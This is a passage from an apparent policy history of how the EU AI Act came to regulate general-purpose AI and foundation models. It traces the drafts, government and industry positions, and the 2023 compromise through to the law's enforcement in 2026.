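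The United States government joined in the following month, when the Czech presidency had taken over but had not yet amended Articles 4a and 4b. According to Euractiv, the US government sent its paper to selected officials in some EU capitals and to the Commission. The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) argues that risk-management duties for all suppliers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because suppliers may know little about how and where customers use their systems. It also recommends deleting the duty to share information if this meant disclosing trade secrets. Edwards had read the same sentence of the draft and feared that the protection of trade secrets would make the duty worthless. The draft can fairly be criticised for allowing both readings.

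### Who can deal with the risk?

The suppliers mainly argued that they cannot manage risks they cannot foresee. Edwards replied that their customers are in a worse position. A small firm that uses a model through an API (an online connection to the supplier's computers) cannot look inside the model to check for bias, and cannot easily correct any bias it has.

Both are right about part of the problem. The supplier of a language model does not know which jobs an employer will advertise, or in which language. The small firm can find this out, so it makes sense for logging and human oversight to stay with the firm. But the supplier can secure its model, document its training data and record its test results without knowing any of this.

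The argument is strongest against Article 4b(6), which makes the supplier consider every possible high-risk use. But even there, "unforeseeable" is an exaggeration, because Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment. A supplier could test its model on sample job applications from men and women without knowing who its customers are. Similar tests for every use on the list would be expensive and only a rough guide to any particular product, but they would be possible.

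Suppliers also differ in how much they can see of their customers' activity. OpenAI told the officials that it offered GPT-3 through an API partly so that it could review new customers and detect repeated abuse. A company that does this has a fairly good view of how its customers use the model, unlike one that publishes its model for anyone to download. Article 4b treats both kinds of supplier alike.

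## From the Council's December 2022 position to the 2023 dispute over foundation models

Czechia took over the Council presidency in July 2022 and wanted telecommunications ministers to agree on a general approach that December. It first asked the other governments about the main open issues. The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which the Czechs had prepared in June, lists four: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. General-purpose AI is not on the list. The French articles on it were only a month old, and the Czech presidency may have thought they could stay as they were, but by late September it had rewritten the most important one.

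### The Czech text

The French version of Article 4b applied five of the high-risk requirements directly to suppliers of general-purpose systems. Under the Czech version, sent out on 23 September 2022, the Commission would first have to specify how the requirements apply to these systems in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it makes under powers the law gives it and with oversight by the member states. According to the presidency's cover note, the Commission would have to carry out a detailed impact assessment beforehand and consider what was technically feasible. It would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt the act.

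The governments had until 2 September to comment on the whole draft, and the presidency used their comments to write the new text. It did not name the governments that had asked for this change.

The solution was attractive because the Commission, with more time and better evidence, could work out something more practical than the French text, which required suppliers to consider every possible high-risk use. But the governments would be voting for duties without knowing what they were. In the recruitment tool example, the large company supplying the language model would have known that duties were coming, but not whether it would have to test the model on job applications.

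Suppliers still had to give downstream providers the information they needed to comply, whether or not the Commission used its power to add detail later. This was probably the most useful part of the French text for the 30-person firm that builds the tool.

The presidency also made smaller corrections. It removed the undefined reference to "statistically significant trends" of misuse and required suppliers to take necessary and proportionate measures against further misuse. It tightened the exemption for small and medium-sized companies so that a large company could not avoid Article 4b by working through a small partner. It announced no change to the condition on misuse that OpenAI had criticised.

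### The general approach and the governments' positions

The ministers adopted the general approach unanimously on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that the provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September. The Council's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), confirms that the implementing act would replace "direct application" of the requirements.

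The unanimous vote on the whole text shows little about what each government thought of its provisions on general-purpose AI. In the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), Germany supported the text but wanted improvements, and referred to written comments it had sent on 8 November. The statement is only a few sentences long and does not mention general-purpose AI. In its comments on the Czech presidency's July draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Italy wanted a narrower definition of AI but left the space beside the definition of general-purpose AI blank.

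Adriaansens (2022) told the Dutch Senate in *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022* that the Dutch government also intended to agree. The minister's letter takes no position on general-purpose AI, but an annex mentions the subject in its account of a panel of small businesses that the government consulted on 22 September. Someone there asked whether all the general-purpose systems underneath a high-risk product would also have to meet the requirements. The officials could not answer this and several other questions because the governments had not yet discussed the relevant articles. Under the Czech text, which came out the next day, some of these systems would have to meet the requirements, in a way the Commission would decide later.

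Belgium supported several Danish proposals on general-purpose AI in *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (Council of the EU, 2022). Suppliers should be able to use regulatory sandboxes and join voluntary codes of conduct, and they should register their systems in the EU database. The Commission should be obliged to specify within 18 months what information suppliers have to share.

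Belgium also suggested a way to protect trade secrets. If a supplier could not share information without revealing them, the downstream provider could refer to the supplier's conformity assessment through the EU database, and only the authorities would see the sensitive details. This would have saved the 30-person firm some paperwork, but it would not have helped the firm find out why its tool ranked one applicant above another.

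Although Belgium and Denmark favoured giving the Commission more power in some areas, they and Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary, Slovakia and Spain wanted to limit its right to write common technical specifications, including those for general-purpose AI. The Commission would have to repeal such specifications once the European standards bodies had published their own standards.

### Industry's response

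Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected to both the duties and the delay. Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) repeated that including general-purpose AI undermined the risk-based approach, and added that it was "not appropriate" to leave so central a question to the EU's administration. The second objection is stronger, because a company deciding in 2023 whether to build a product on another company's model could not have planned for rules that might appear two or three years later. Parliament would also have had less control over an implementing act than over the law itself.

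Bitkom offered amendments in case the Council's approach survived. It proposed that the Commission assign each requirement to whichever company could best control the risk, if necessary through a contract between them. It also proposed that a supplier that had excluded high-risk uses be able to permit one for a particular customer, if that customer agreed in writing to take on the supplier's duties. The supplier would then have to provide the essential information. This arrangement is sensible between two large companies, but a firm with 30 employees would probably have to sign whatever terms the supplier offered. That would largely bring back the allocation of duties in the Slovenian presidency's Article 52a.

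BusinessEurope's *Statement on Potential AI Act General Approach* (2022), published a week before the vote, warned that Europe could be cut off from systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. It called the effect on open source "unknown" and asked for an impact assessment that covered how duties would be divided in the supply chain. The Council provided for an assessment, but it would take place only after the law had settled that suppliers would have duties.

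### Parliament turns to foundation models

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI familiar to the public. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets Parliament's amendments beside the Council's text. The main difference is that the Council's articles covered general-purpose AI systems, whereas Parliament's Article 28b covered foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A model becomes a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface.

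Article 28b set out the duties in the law itself. Before releasing a foundation model, its provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. It would also have to control the quality of the training data, test the model, limit its energy use, register it and write documentation for downstream providers. Providers of generative models would also have to prevent illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The duties would cover open-source models and apply whether or not a model could be used for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment.

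Parliament also added an Article 28a against unfair contract terms that a larger company imposes on a small firm or start-up. Suppliers could use such terms to make a right to information useless, and none of the Council's drafts had addressed this old problem as directly.

The trilogues began on the day of Parliament's vote. By October the Spanish presidency was looking for a compromise, which it outlined in a note to the member states' ambassadors of 17 October. All providers of foundation models would document and evaluate their models and give downstream providers information. The most capable models would face more:

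- outside experts, approved by a new AI Office, would regularly try to make the model fail or misbehave;
- independent auditors would check that the provider was meeting its transparency duties;
- the provider would assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a threat to public health or massive disinformation.

General-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users would also need outside testing and risk management. For high-risk uses, the presidency improved on the French text. A supplier would have to comply only for the high-risk uses it allowed. If it excluded such uses, it would have to detect and prevent them, whereas under the French text a sentence in the terms of use would have been enough.

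### The opposition of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, reported by Euractiv, proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU could introduce them if companies repeatedly broke the codes. The three governments wanted the law to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology.

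This argument was close to the case for the Slovenian exemption, but European companies now supported it. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, were developing large language models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral. The companies feared that rules on models would burden them just as they were trying to catch up with American competitors. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued publicly that the Act should remain a product safety law and regulate applications. Lobbying probably influenced the governments' position, which closely matched the companies' interests, but governments that wanted a domestic AI industry also had their own reasons for it.

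France drafted the 2022 text as Council presidency but spoke for itself in 2023, so it would be wrong to say that it turned against its own text.

The three governments' proposal gave a small firm no way to compel its supplier to help, the same weakness Lilian Edwards had found in Article 52a. The proposed code carried no penalties, so the supplier would have little reason to hand over anything inconvenient.

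### From the November draft to the final deal

The Spanish presidency's next draft, in its note of 28 November, dropped the outside testers and independent auditors proposed six weeks earlier, along with the separate category for widely used systems. The presidency described the remaining duties as "very limited" and said it had considered the governments' latest comments. Given the timing, opposition from three of the largest member states probably had an effect.

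But the duties were still binding, even on companies that declined to join a code. All providers of general-purpose AI models, the term that now replaced "foundation models", would evaluate and document them, inform downstream providers, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk would also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The codes that the three governments had wanted became one way to comply. A provider could follow a code that the Commission had approved, or show by other adequate means that it was meeting its duties.

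The presidency presumed that a model had the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training had used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It treated 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of significant reach. Training computation is a crude measure of danger because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. However, a provider can calculate it before release more easily than it can calculate harm.

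This draft kept the Czech solution for general-purpose systems rather than models. If customers could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet requirements that the Commission would adapt by implementing act, again within 18 months. According to a footnote, a provider wanting to exclude such uses should have technical means to prevent them, such as making the system refuse certain requests.

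The treatment of open-source models remained unsettled until the last days of the negotiations. The presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, would have exempted models from most of the duties, except those on systemic risk, if their parameters, architecture and usage information were public. This mattered to Mistral, which had released its first model for free download in September.

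The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. Gibson Dunn's *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) explains that the rules on general-purpose AI would apply 12 months after the law was final, earlier than most of the Act. The final threshold for systemic risk was 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the November draft, so it covered more models.

France still had reservations, particularly about trade secrets and the burden on European developers. It held out longer than Germany and Italy but accepted the text on 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors approved it unanimously.

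### Old questions and new ones

Much of the 2023 dispute continued the debate of 2021 and 2022 over how to divide duties between the company that trains a model and the company that sells a product built on it. Negotiators agreed that the model's developer should at least provide information, though trade secrets still limited what it had to reveal.

The November draft no longer exempted suppliers because of their size. A small supplier of a powerful model had the same basic duties as a large one, although the codes were to take its size into account. This was better for the small supplier's customers. Open-source models, by contrast, gained a partial exemption in the final law.

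In the drafts of 2021 and 2022, a general-purpose system needed regulation because somebody might use it to rank job applicants or score borrowers. By late 2023 the negotiators also wanted to regulate some models for a new reason, systemic risk, which meant the harm a model could do to society as a whole, whether or not it was part of a high-risk product. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, could not have dealt with that risk.

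The politics had also changed by 2023. In 2022 the best-known suppliers opposing the French text were American, so a European government could support duties on them with little harm to its own industry. That was harder once the duties could also affect Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

### The law in late 2026

According to the European Commission, the adopted Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many products. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists four duties for providers: writing technical documentation, giving downstream providers the information they need, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the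 risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A code of practice was ready by then, and both Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it.

*Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* explains that the chapter containing these duties does not cover general-purpose systems. The Act's ordinary rules determine whether a system is high-risk. The Act therefore omits the special implementing act that the Council had planned for general-purpose systems. In the recruitment example, the large company has to document its model and inform the 30-person firm, which is the provider of the high-risk tool.

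Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and restrict its sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does this work, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

An amending law passed in 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changes that division of labour when one company makes both the model and the system. The AI Office is then generally responsible for the system too, but Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* notes that the law lists exceptions where national authorities remain in charge. This could matter if the large company sold its own recruitment tool. The amending law also reuses the old number *Article 4a* for a provision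 on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, which is unrelated to general-purpose AI.

The same law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission can now enforce the duties of the language model's supplier, but most of the small firm's duties do not yet apply.
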